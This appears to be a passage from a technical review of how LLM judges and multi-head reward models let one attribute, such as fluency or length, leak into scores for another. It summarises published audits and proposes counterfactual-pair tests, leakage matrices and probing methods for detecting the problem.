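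Spelling mistakes lowered the grammaticality score by 3.65 points, as they should, but also lowered coherence by 1.16 and informativeness by 0.61. Contradicting the source lowered the non-contradiction score by 3.68 points, but also lowered grammaticality by 2.78, although the sentences were as grammatical as before. Adding details that the source didn't support lowered grammaticality by only 0.41. Leakage in this judge therefore went both ways between style and facts, and its size depended on the kind of factual error.

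GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall, but worse at keeping the other scores unchanged. Explicit instructions to consider only the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. Anchoring between scores cannot explain these results, because each criterion had its own prompt. Both models are now old, so the error sizes may not apply to current judges, but the test still works on any judge.

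### Factor collapse on Arena-Hard Auto

Arena-Hard Auto is a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries, on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. Each verdict was one of five options, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which the researchers converted to a score from 1 to 5. They instructed the judges in the prompt not to mix criteria.

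In the main setting, most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, averaged over the four judges. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, meaning the five criteria behave almost like a single score.

It is harder to tell how much of the collapse the judges caused. The models under comparison ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that probably does worse on nearly everything, so much of the correlation could be true halo. The rubric also links the criteria. According to it, short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, and typos count against correctness. Dividing the 0.93 into true and illusory halo would require independent human scores on the same five criteria.

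Feuer and colleagues introduced two diagnostics. The first, schematic adherence, is the share of variation in the overall verdict that the criterion scores explain. They fit a regression in which o is the overall verdict on a comparison, f_1 to f_5 are the criterion scores, and ε is whatever the scores leave unexplained:

o = β_0 + β_1 f_1 + … + β_5 f_5 + ε

A second version adds squares and products of the scores, in case a judge combines them in a more complicated way. The better of the two fits left these shares unexplained:

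| Judge | Unexplained variance in the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

DeepSeek's overall verdicts were only weakly related to its criterion scores. Failed replies may partly explain this, because the software recorded "no preference" whenever it could not extract a verdict. That happened for about 13% of DeepSeek's scores in the main setting and 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's.

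High schematic adherence does not rule out a halo effect. If a judge copied one overall impression into all five criteria, the scores would explain the verdict perfectly. Even GPT-4o-mini's figure, the best in the table, is compatible with a strong halo. The diagnostic does not measure whether the criterion scores differ from one another for the right reasons, which a developer who trains heads on them needs to know.

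The second diagnostic, psychometric validity, combines consistency with separation. For each criterion it is

V = (1 − φ) × ½ (A + D)

Here φ is the share of missing scores. A is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the criterion's scores are across questions, rescaled so that 0.70 becomes 0 and 0.95 becomes 1. D is the harmonic mean of two rescaled measures of separation. The first compares how strongly a criterion follows its own underlying factor with how strongly it follows any other. The second, the heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT), is the average correlation between different criteria divided by the average correlation within a criterion. If scores correlate at 0.45 between criteria and 0.50 within them, HTMT is 0.90, above the usual limit of 0.85.

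D falls to zero once HTMT reaches 0.85, but V can still be 0.5 for a very consistent judge with fully merged criteria, so it is safer to check HTMT separately. Like a raw correlation, HTMT does not distinguish true halo from illusory halo.

Feuer and colleagues also had judges score correctness, conciseness and style in isolation. The absolute scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. The researchers conclude that collecting all the scores in one reply did not cause the failures. A stable ranking may reassure someone who runs a leaderboard, especially when the models differ so much in ability, but a reward model trains on the scores of individual responses, and those changed. In a follow-up, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) add calibrated noise to limit the average effect of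 a measured bias, but noise cannot separate attributes that a judge has merged.

### An audit that reversed its own comparison

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a pre-registered audit, Sunkavalli (2026) applied the methods that psychologists use on human raters to 12 LLM judges. Each judge scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. It scored each essay three times, marking five competencies in a single call each time. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to account for essay quality, judge severity and competency difficulty, then calculated the residual halo and averaged it over the pairs of competencies.

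Residual halo averaged 0.26 across the judges and ranged from 0.15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The judges' correlations with the human total scores varied much less, from 0.47 to 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.51 and Nova 2 Lite 0.50, although Nova's residual halo was more than three times as high. A developer who compared the two only by their agreement with human totals would have missed the difference in halo.

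Sunkavalli first tested whether the judges had more halo than people by comparing them with trained raters who had marked English essays on different rubrics. The raters' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set of essays and 0.26 on the other. The difference between the judges' average and the pooled human figure of 0.15 exceeded the preset margin by only 0.016.

Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges mark the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and analysed all the marks together. The result reversed:

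| Essay set | Residual halo, LLM judges | Residual halo, two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On each set, one human rater showed at least as much halo as every judge. The human raters' residual halo was 0.00 to 0.26 when their marks were analysed alone, but 0.36 to 0.59 when they were analysed with the judges' marks.

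A likely reason is that residual halo depends on the estimate of each essay's quality. If a human rater gives an essay one point more than usual on every trait, the extra point counts as halo unless the estimate rises to match. The estimate largely does so when it comes mainly from that rater and a like-minded colleague, but not when it comes mainly from 11 LLM judges that gave the essay ordinary marks. The joint analysis included all 11 judges and only two human raters, which may have favoured the judges.

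Residual halo also depends on the rubric. If two traits overlap by definition, their marks can stay correlated even after adjusting for a single estimate of essay quality, so a residual halo of 0.3 on one rubric may be worse than 0.4 on another. Sunkavalli considers the comparison with humans unresolved, and acknowledges running the second check only after the first result was known and a reviewer had questioned it. Comparisons among the 12 judges on the ENEM essays are safer, because the essays, rubric and analysis are the same for every judge.

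### One call per criterion

The simplest remedy is to ask for each score in a separate call, so that no earlier score can influence it. Sunkavalli tried this with six inexpensive judges on 125 of the ENEM essays. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed less halo. This experiment was exploratory, and some of the fall may be due to independent random variation between calls, which lowers the correlation between scores even if the judge is no better at distinguishing the qualities. The original calls also limited replies to 100 tokens, so the results may not apply to judges that reason at length before scoring.

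*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the two methods on more varied material. HealthBench, one of its datasets, pairs medical conversations with checklists of criteria that a response either meets or fails. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the separate and joint verdicts matched on every criterion for only 36% of responses. Random variation doesn't explain this, since repeated runs of each judge agreed at least 98% of the time.

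The 36% figure overstates the disagreement, because a single changed verdict prevents a match. The two methods agreed on individual criteria 89% of the time, and at that rate ten independent criteria would all match in only about 30% of cases. Graded scores were less stable. On FLASK, which has just three skills scored from 1 to 5, Qwen3-32B's scores for individual skills agreed only 70% of the time.

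The same work trains judges to give joint verdicts closer to their separate ones. The judge writes a joint evaluation, and a slowly updated copy of the judge processes each part of that evaluation with only the relevant criterion in its prompt. Training then moves the judge's predictions towards the copy's. For Qwen3-8B on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, the share of responses whose joint and separate scores matched on every criterion rose from 22% to 59%. Qwen3-32B did not improve on HealthBench. The method could suit a judge that scores outputs during reinforcement learning, where separate calls may be too slow, but any halo effect in the separate scores carries over to the joint ones.

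Separate calls don't remove that halo either. Hu and colleagues found that judges confused criteria even with one criterion per prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, on graded criteria, judges agreed with one another more than with human labels, whichever way the judges scored the criteria. Separate calls are still a sensible default for a labelled dataset because they are cheap. Sunkavalli made 110,571 calls for about $460. At that price, labelling all 21,362 HelpSteer2 responses on five attributes separately would cost roughly $440, though longer replies would cost more.

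### Does the verdict depend on the criterion?

Even when a judge scores one criterion at a time, its verdicts may depend little on what the criterion requires. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers from Gemma and LLaMA. They used another model to rewrite one criterion per conversation to require the opposite. Because the conversation and answer stayed the same, the judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, should have reversed its verdict every time. It did so for 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of LLaMA's. Two verdicts chosen by independent coin tosses would differ half the time.

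In almost all of the failures, the judge marked both the original and the reversed criterion as unmet. This happened for 82.4% of Gemma's answers and 64.7% of LLaMA's, while the judge marked both as met for only 0.8% and 3.1%. A good overall impression would have led it to mark both as met more often. The results look more like a tendency to answer "not met", which is a different fault from a halo effect but equally damaging to labels.

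Some of these verdicts may have been correct. If a criterion asks for the right dose and its reversal asks for a wrong dose, an answer that mentions no dose meets neither. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the reversals by hand, but the results don't show how many were strict negations. A companion experiment reversed the answers instead of the criteria. For each of 493 criteria, the judge received one answer written to meet the criterion and one written to violate it. It got both verdicts right for 37.7% of the criteria and both wrong for 17.8%. The judge is a small model from 2024, so these rates are a reason to test a newer judge but don't predict how well it would do.

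A judge can also pass every test for leakage by never changing its scores. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures two rates. Invariance is how often the verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't affect it, and sensitivity is how often it changes after an edit that should. A judge that gives every answer the same score has perfect invariance but zero sensitivity.

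One study tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, with human annotators deciding which edits changed the right answer. At an invariance of 0.945, sensitivity was only 0.319, so the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered. They noticed more often when an edit made a claim cover more situations than when it made the claim sound more certain, and the two rates differed by 0.121. Crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment were similarly swayed by assertive answers, so replacing people with a judge may not remove this bias.

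### A checking procedure

No study has established how much halo is acceptable in training labels. The limits below are judgment calls based on how the errors would affect a policy, and they apply to each attribute separately. The rows use accuracy and style as the example.

| Check | Number of items | Result that should stop training |
|---|---|---|
| Regress the judge's accuracy labels on verified accuracy and verified style | 300 responses | The weight on style is over a quarter of the weight on accuracy |
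| Change only the style | 100 pairs | The accuracy label moves over a quarter as far, per point of change, as it does for factual edits |
| Change only the facts | 100 pairs | The accuracy label moves the right way in fewer than half the pairs |
| Reverse the criterion | 100 strict negations | The verdict reverses in fewer than 80 cases |
| Score jointly, separately, and jointly again | 300 responses | None, but use separate calls if the two methods differ more than the two joint runs |

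The limit is a quarter because, at that ratio, a policy gains as much accuracy reward from four points of style as from one point of real accuracy. Four points is the full range of a 1-to-5 scale, so the largest possible improvement in style could hide only one point of lost accuracy. The invented labels with weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.3 on fluency would fail, because their ratio is 0.375. A safety score might need a stricter limit.

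A few hundred items are enough to find a judge's large faults but not to rule out smaller ones. If score changes have a standard deviation of 1 point across pairs, 100 pairs give a 95% interval of about ±0.2 points around the average change. For the regression, 300 responses typically give an interval of about ±0.1 around each weight when all the scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the interval includes the limit, the developer should add items before deciding.

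People who did not write the edits should confirm what changed and by how much. Chen and colleagues also used different model families to write, verify and judge the edits, which stops one model's blind spots from affecting every stage. The factual edits should be serious enough that a careful human would change the score, because a trivial mistake is too small to show up on a five-point scale. For a graded attribute, the developer can reverse the scale so that 1 is best and check that the scores reverse too.

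The verified scores also need careful interpretation, because a judge can match ordinary human labels for the wrong reasons. Chen and colleagues found that simple predictors using only surface features could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons. Exact agreement can also make a judge look worse than it is. In Rao and Callison-Burch's HelpSteer2 sample, giving every response the same score matched 60.0% of the human labels, more than any of the three low-cost LLM judges did. A judge that is always one point too harsh would score poorly on exact agreement, but its error would do little harm to a reward model. The regression avoids this problem because its constant term absorbs the harshness.

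A high correlation between the judge's labels is not by itself a reason to stop training. But if verified accuracy and style correlate at 0.3 on the 300 responses and the judge's labels for them correlate at 0.9, the edited pairs should show which label is wrong.

When a judge fails, the developer can have it score each attribute in a separate call and run the checks again. Averaging repeated calls won't help, because it removes random variation and leaves the bias. If the accuracy labels still fail, the developer can have people label accuracy and use the judge only for the attributes that passed, or train the other heads without an accuracy head. Including the bad labels is riskiest when the backbone is trained along with the heads, because the damage can then spread to the other attributes.

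The judge also has to stay the same throughout labelling. Sunkavalli found that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered ENEM totals by an average of 133 points out of 1,000. If each version labelled half of a dataset, marks for all the attributes would tend to be lower in one half, which would add a correlation between them unrelated to the responses. The developer can avoid this by fixing the version if the provider allows it, or otherwise rescore the same set of responses at regular intervals to check for changes. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but the smallest, a shift of 19 points, took about 100.

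## Testing the heads by changing one attribute at a time

Leakage can arise in a reward model's backbone or heads even when its labels pass every check, so the developer has to test the trained heads as well as the labels. The test uses counterfactual pairs, each made up of two outputs that differ in one attribute and match as closely as possible in the others.

The results go into a leakage matrix, with one row for each attribute the developer changed and one column for each head. The diagonal cells measure how strongly each head responds to its own attribute, and the other cells measure leakage.

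### The procedure

1. Choose the attributes and write down what each one covers under the rubric. The list should also include qualities that have no head, such as formatting or a confident tone, because a policy can change those too.
2. Make a few hundred pairs per attribute, from prompts like those the policy will receive. Raise the attribute in half of the responses and lower it in the rest.
3. Verify the pairs. People who did not write the edits should rate both versions on every attribute, without knowing which is the original.
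4. Score both versions with every head. The backbone processes each version only once, since all the heads share its hidden state.
5. Subtract the score of the version with less of the attribute from the score of the version with more, and divide by the head's usual spread.
6. Average the results over the pairs and enter them in the matrix with a confidence interval.

The entry for attribute j and head k is then

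M_jk = average of [ r_k(version with more of j) − r_k(version with less of j) ] / s_k

where s_k is the standard deviation of head k's scores over a large set of ordinary responses. An entry of 0.5 means that the edit moved the score by half its usual spread, whatever scale the head uses. Dividing by the spread within a handful of pairs is risky. Nadaf included small bias tests of this kind in a software library, and on ArmoRM two pairs produced an effect of −11.92 standard deviations for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). A single pair produced an infinite effect for repetition. Nadaf describes both as products of the tiny samples.

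Verifying the edits takes most of the work, though a language model can do some of it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, a 2025 paper on training with edited answers, records a pass or fail for each edit. In one example, the edits meant to improve accuracy, completeness, clarity and format passed, but the one meant to improve conciseness failed. The checking model can also have a halo effect. If its accuracy judgments depend on fluency, it will wrongly flag a fluency edit as changing the facts, and the developer will throw away a good pair. Listing the factual claims in each version and comparing the lists is safer than asking for a second accuracy score.

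Every edit also changes some wording, and a head may respond to the wording alone. *Compared to What?* (2026), which studies edited prompts for language models in general, recommends comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. On one medical dataset, only 5 of 120 tests were significant against that baseline. A leakage matrix should therefore include a control row of pairs that differ only in wording.

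### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests heads for accuracy, fluency and length on 200 pairs per row. The accuracy head's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 over ordinary responses, and making answers more fluent raises them by 0.24 on average, so the entry is 0.24 / 0.8 = 0.30. If the 200 differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% interval is

1.96 × 0.4 / (√200 × 0.8) ≈ 0.07

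on either side. Here is the full matrix, with invented figures and the same ±0.07 for every entry:

| Edit | Accuracy head | Fluency head | Length head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy raised by 2 points | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Fluency raised by 2 points | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.05 |
| Length doubled, no new claims | 0.14 | −0.12 | 1.40 |
| Control: wording only | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

After subtracting the control row, the effect of fluency on the accuracy head is 0.25, with an interval of about ±0.10. The interval is wider than before because the control has its own error, but it still excludes zero. The effect of length on the accuracy head falls to 0.09 ± 0.10, so these pairs don't establish any leakage from length. Leakage between accuracy and fluency is mostly from fluency to the accuracy head, since better facts move the fluency head by only 0.02 more than the control does. A correlation between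 the two scores could not have shown this direction, because correlation is symmetric.

The fluency score may drop for longer answers because padding makes the prose clumsier, rather than because of leakage. The verifiers' fluency ratings would show whether the writing got worse.

The developer can judge how much the leakage matters by comparing it with the head's response to its own attribute. Both edits changed their attribute by two points, so a point of fluency raises the accuracy score a third as much (0.25 / 0.75) as a point of real accuracy. This is over the limit of a quarter suggested above for labels, but the interval, roughly 0.22 to 0.45, includes values below that limit. With about 400 pairs per row, the whole interval would be above a quarter if the estimate stayed the same.

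Larger matrices produce more false positives. With 19 heads and one row for each, 342 cells lie off the diagonal, and about 17 of them would appear significant at the 5% level even if nothing leaked. The developer can use wider intervals or retest the most important cells on new pairs.

### When an edit changes more than it should

Accuracy, fluency and length are hard to change separately. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a language model lengthened an answer about exercise. The longer version also mentions jogging, 30 minutes of exercise a day and a fall in cortisol, a stress hormone. These are new factual claims, so an accuracy head could correctly score the two versions differently.

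An experiment on LLM judges suggests how often this might happen. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) took answers to 105 medical questions, each with an expert-written checklist of criteria. A language model edited the answers to change one criterion at a time, without seeing the rest of the checklist. When an edit made an answer fail a criterion it had met, the answer also failed at least one other criterion on the same list in 53% of cases. When an edit made an answer meet a criterion it had failed, it also newly met another in 29% of cases. The design is close to a leakage matrix, but it can't show whether the edit changed both qualities or the judge confused them.

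The difference between 53% and 29% is a good reason to examine improvements and damage separately before averaging them. Deleting a paragraph can remove several good qualities at once, while adding a missing fact usually supplies only one.

If the verifiers rated both versions on every attribute, regression can account for the unwanted changes. For each head k, the developer fits

change in r_k = b_1k × (change in attribute 1) + … + b_Jk × (change in attribute J) + error

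using all the pairs together. The coefficient b_jk estimates the leakage from j to k with the other rated attributes held fixed. It can't correct for a quality that nobody rated, such as typos.

### Rewriting twice

RATE, the method Reber and colleagues developed, deals with unwanted changes without having to list them. A language model rewrites a response to change the attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. The comparison is between the two rewrites, and the original is left out. For a response that starts without attribute j, the effect on head k is

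r_k(first rewrite, with j) − r_k(second rewrite, without j)

If the language model tidies every text it rewrites, both rewrites are tidy and the effect of tidying cancels out. Reber and colleagues applied the method to overall rewards, but it works the same way for a single head.

In one of their examples, ArmoRM scored a roughly typed answer about the advantages of solid-state drives at 0.134, a longer rewrite at 0.174, and a second rewrite that shortened it again at 0.163. The estimated effect of length is 0.040 when comparing the original with the longer rewrite, but only 0.010 when comparing the two rewrites. About three-quarters of the apparent effect came from changes that the second rewrite left in place, which probably included better capitalisation and formatting.

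Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a case where they knew the correct answer, by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score, but typos may well lower it. In one example, the original review scored −7.6. A rewrite that began with a consonant scored −5.6, because GPT-4o had also fixed the typos, and a second rewrite, which began with a vowel again, scored the same. Comparing the original with a single rewrite would attribute a two-point loss to the vowel, but comparing the two rewrites, as RATE does, gives the correct answer of zero. Over the whole dataset, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as the typos increased. The single-rewrite estimate did not, and neither did the naive estimate, which compares the average scores of unrewritten responses with and without the attribute.

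Naive estimates also differed from RATE's on reward models in actual use. They were much larger for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the "length bias" reported for reward models may come from naive evaluation, since longer answers in a dataset often differ in other ways. They also compared a reward model with a successor whose developers had tried to remove its length bias. RATE's estimates showed less improvement than the naive ones, and signs that the newer model had begun to penalise complexity.

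The unwanted changes cancel only if they do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the attribute. Fixing typos meets the first condition, but adding claims while lengthening an answer does not, because shortening the answer removes them again. The two rewrites then differ in both length and content, and RATE attributes the whole difference in score to length. A developer testing whether length affects the accuracy score should ask for wordier phrasing with no new claims, and check that both versions make the same claims.

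The instructions also need trial and error, because GPT-4o sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it. The attribute also has to make sense for the response. When asked to give a neutral question about folding clothes a negative tone, GPT-4o described the clothes as "frustratingly square". Cost is less of an obstacle, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### Three sources of pairs

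Rewrites by a language model work well for changing fluency, tone, length and formatting, where a developer needs many pairs and the facts should stay the same. They work less well for accuracy, because a model asked to introduce an error may also change the explanation around it.

For accuracy, fluent text with planted factual errors is a better source. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of this kind, and people verified each planted error in its general chat answers. One correct answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong version replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave a longer wrong version 4.66, so an extra clause raised the score far more than the error lowered it.

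RM-Bench also provides each right and wrong answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) still uses this design to test for bias. In Liu and colleagues' 2024 tests, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer 74.7% of the time when both answers had the same style. This fell to 46.6%, below chance, when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

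Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025), another benchmark, used both kinds, and reward models were worst at rejecting wrong answers that a language model had produced without being told to make mistakes. The type of error mattered little for ranking the reward models, whose scores on the different sets correlated above 0.85. It matters more for a leakage matrix because planted errors, if unusually easy to detect, exaggerate how strongly the accuracy head responds to accuracy and make leakage look small by comparison.

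The remaining option is to find natural pairs in a rated dataset. HelpSteer2 has two responses to each prompt, so a developer can pick pairs whose verbosity ratings differ widely and whose other ratings are close. These pairs avoid the side effects of rewriting. However, the quality of the match depends on the accuracy of the ratings, which may contain a halo effect, and the responses can differ in qualities that the annotators didn't rate. Well-matched pairs can also be scarce when two attributes usually go together.

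A developer can use planted errors for the accuracy row and double rewrites for the style rows, then check the most worrying cells on natural pairs. If a cell is large on rewrites but near zero on natural pairs, the head may be responding to a pattern that the rewriting model introduces.

### An audit of ArmoRM's heads

An independent audit of ArmoRM, posted online in 2026, used natural pairs to test the heads one by one. On 1,600 responses from a public preference dataset, the helpfulness and correctness scores had a rank correlation of 0.94. The HelpSteer labels used to train those two heads correlate at 0.85. The correlation between the heads' scores could be higher because a head's predictions contain less random error than one annotator's ratings.

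The auditor then selected HelpSteer2 pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points on one attribute and by no more than one point on each of the others. On 200 pairs that differed in verbosity, the verbosity head gave the more verbose response the higher score 95% of the time, so it clearly responds to its own attribute. On about 200 other pairs that differed in helpfulness, the helpfulness head ranked the more helpful response higher 67% of the time, less often than the safety head, which did so 71% of the time.

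The safety head tracked helpfulness better than the helpfulness head did, but only by about eight pairs. A real difference would mean that the labels on the heads are misleading, but this one is probably not statistically significant. Both heads scored the same pairs, so the gap would be significant only if they disagreed on about a dozen pairs or fewer. Given the correlation of 0.71 that the audit found between their scores, they probably disagreed on several times as many.

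The responses were also loosely matched, because helpfulness and correctness are so closely correlated in HelpSteer2 that a response rated two points more helpful was probably a point more correct. HelpSteer2 has the same five attributes as the HelpSteer data used to train ArmoRM, which makes the test easier than one with new definitions. A leakage matrix also needs the size of each difference, and a count of correct rankings gives only the direction.

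The auditor may also have attached some names to the wrong outputs. The audit reports separate results for safety and harmlessness, and others for engagement and depth, but ArmoRM has a single safety head and none for engagement or depth. The 95% result suggests that the verbosity label is right, but the comparison with safety is weak evidence at best.

### Stronger tests of overall scores

Larger and better controlled experiments exist for models that give a single score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for biases towards length, confident wording, agreement with the user and the writing styles of particular language models. Four of the models were near the top of the field, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

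To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems, where an answer can be longer without being less correct. Each problem had a wrong answer (averaging 184 words), a short correct answer (171 words) and a long correct answer (477 words). A model unaffected by length would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was short or long. All five models failed this test. The DeBERTa model favoured the longer answers, while several of the newer models penalised them and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer. The researchers link this penalty to training data that developers had selected to remove the old preference for length.

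To test for overconfidence, they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A small penalty for hedging a correct answer is defensible, but the answer should still score higher than a wrong one. All the models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge.

The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model could already answer correctly. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. Reward models should still take users' suggestions into account, because users are sometimes right. When the user suggested the correct answer, the models favoured it 60% to almost 100% of the time.

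The evidence on writing style is weaker. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each response was under one language model than under a group of others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations. They did not rewrite responses in another model's style while holding quality fixed, so some of the correlation may reflect real differences in quality.

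These results, and those for Fein and colleagues' method of correcting some of the biases, concern overall scores. Running the same pairs through a multi-head model would show which heads respond. An accuracy head, for example, should barely respond to a hedge, because the hedge doesn't change the answer.

Bharadwaj and colleagues show why such tests also need human judgments. They used double rewrites to make answers longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list, and scored them with four reward models trained on the same preference data. Across the five changes, these models and three LLM judges disagreed with the majority of human raters 39.4% of the time. The models and human raters both strongly favoured lists and disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs, but they disagreed more than half the time on vague and jargon-filled answers. A large effect on an overall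 score is therefore not always a fault. To test a single head this way, human raters would have to judge only that head's attribute, and with 100 pairs per change the estimates would be fairly rough.

### The missing head-by-head study

No published study appears to have measured a full leakage matrix, with verified edits and confidence intervals, for a current multi-head language reward model. Researchers have scored edited faces with image reward models, but that work doesn't establish how much leakage occurs with text.

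Liu and colleagues came closest with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a model trained on HelpSteer2 that scores correctness and verbosity separately. They plotted the two scores for right and wrong answers in concise and detailed versions. The correctness score clearly separated right from wrong only in the safety category, where one response typically refuses a harmful request and the other complies. Right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in mathematics and code, which shows that the correctness head responded weakly to correctness. However, the scatter plot doesn't measure how far verbosity moved the correctness score within each pair. Nadaf's small bias tests averaged ArmoRM's 19 heads into one direction, although the same library can extract the heads separately.

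Much of the material for a proper study already exists. RM-Bench has about 900 prompts in chat, mathematics and code, each with six responses, and ArmoRM could produce all 19 scores for each response in a single pass. Comparing right and wrong answers in the same style would fill the accuracy row, and comparing detailed answers with and without Markdown would fill a formatting row. The length row would be less reliable, because Liu and colleagues made the concise versions by summarising. In the chat category, summarising cuts correct answers from an average of 351 tokens to 40, which must remove content as well as words. For length and fluency, a developer would have to write and verify new pairs.

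## Looking for the source of leakage inside the network

A leakage matrix can show that an accuracy head responds to fluency, but not why. The fault lies in the representation if the hidden state encodes accuracy and fluency too similarly for any head to separate them, and in the readout if the hidden state keeps them separate but the head puts weight on both. The difference matters to a developer because refitting a linear head on saved hidden states takes minutes, whereas changing the representation means retraining the backbone.

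### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher fits to a network's hidden states while leaving the network unchanged. To probe for accuracy, the researcher saves the hidden states the network produces for responses with verified accuracy scores, fits the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, as a linear head does. If the probe predicts accuracy well from the final hidden state, a linear head could too, but the existing head may use different weights.

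Suppose one number in the hidden state tracks accuracy, another tracks fluency, and the accuracy head's score is the accuracy number plus 0.3 times the fluency number. A probe could recover accuracy perfectly from the hidden state, but the head's score would still rise with fluency.

Early probing studies found many kinds of information in networks, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. However, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) cautions that a high probe score means that information is available, not that it does much to shape the representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adds that a network's later layers may be unable to use what a probe finds. This is a serious problem for probes on middle layers, but it is less serious for probes on a reward model's final hidden state, because only the head comes afterwards and a linear probe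 has the same form as the head.

Probes can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Beyond Decodability* gives the example of a classifier that identifies grammatical categories with 85% accuracy, perhaps only because it recognises individual words. A probe for accuracy can similarly rely on fluency if the accurate answers in its training set are also the fluent ones. The developer therefore needs labelled responses in which accuracy and fluency vary independently, and should also test the trained probe on counterfactual pairs.

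A failed linear probe is poor evidence that the hidden state lacks the information. The probe may have had too few training examples, or the information may be in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. A more flexible probe might find it, but *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports a concern that such a probe may learn features the network itself doesn't use. A linear probe is enough for a developer whose reward heads are linear, because those heads can't extract anything that requires a more flexible probe.

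Every probe also needs controls. A linear regression with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labels on 300 responses, so a perfect fit to the training data is not evidence of a real relationship. Shuffling the labels between responses and refitting the probe shows what score it can reach when the labels are unrelated to the responses. Matched baselines show what score is possible without the reward model's hidden states. Useful ones include always predicting the most common label, using only surface features such as length and punctuation, and using the hidden states of the same language model before reward training.

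### Six probing tasks for reward models

Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used probes to compare reward models in *Probing Preference Representations*. Their benchmark, MRMBench, has six tasks. The harmlessness labels come from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity labels come from HelpSteer. For each task, the researchers froze the reward model and trained a linear classifier on its final hidden state, using roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses. An easy version of the benchmark merges the labels into two classes, and a hard version merges them into three.

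On the easy version, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 75.2% and a reward model built on it averaged 79.6%, so preference training seems to make these qualities somewhat easier to read. No reward model ranked high on all six tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training data may neglect some qualities or that current training methods may balance them badly.

The main results omit an important baseline, the score from always giving the most common label. RM-Mistral-7B and RM-Gemma-2B, two reward models of different sizes built on different language models, both scored exactly 74.5% on correctness and 90.9% on complexity. Their scores are unlikely to match so closely unless both probes gave nearly every response the same label. If so, a probe can reach 74.5% on correctness, the highest score in the results, without using any information about the response.

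This affects ArmoRM directly, because one of the tested models is the preference model that supplied its frozen backbone. That model scored 69.8% on correctness. The fault could therefore lie in the representation, but the score doesn't prove that ArmoRM's hidden state lacks information about correctness. A probe can score lower than always guessing the most common label and still carry some information, especially if it was trained on more balanced labels. The evidence that the hidden state encodes harmlessness is stronger, since the same model scored 83.2% while the weakest reward models scored 54.5%.

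On the hard version, RM-Mistral-7B reached only 21.4% on coherence, while random guessing among three labels would get about 33%. A probe that does worse than guessing has probably fitted badly, so its score is almost no evidence about the hidden state.

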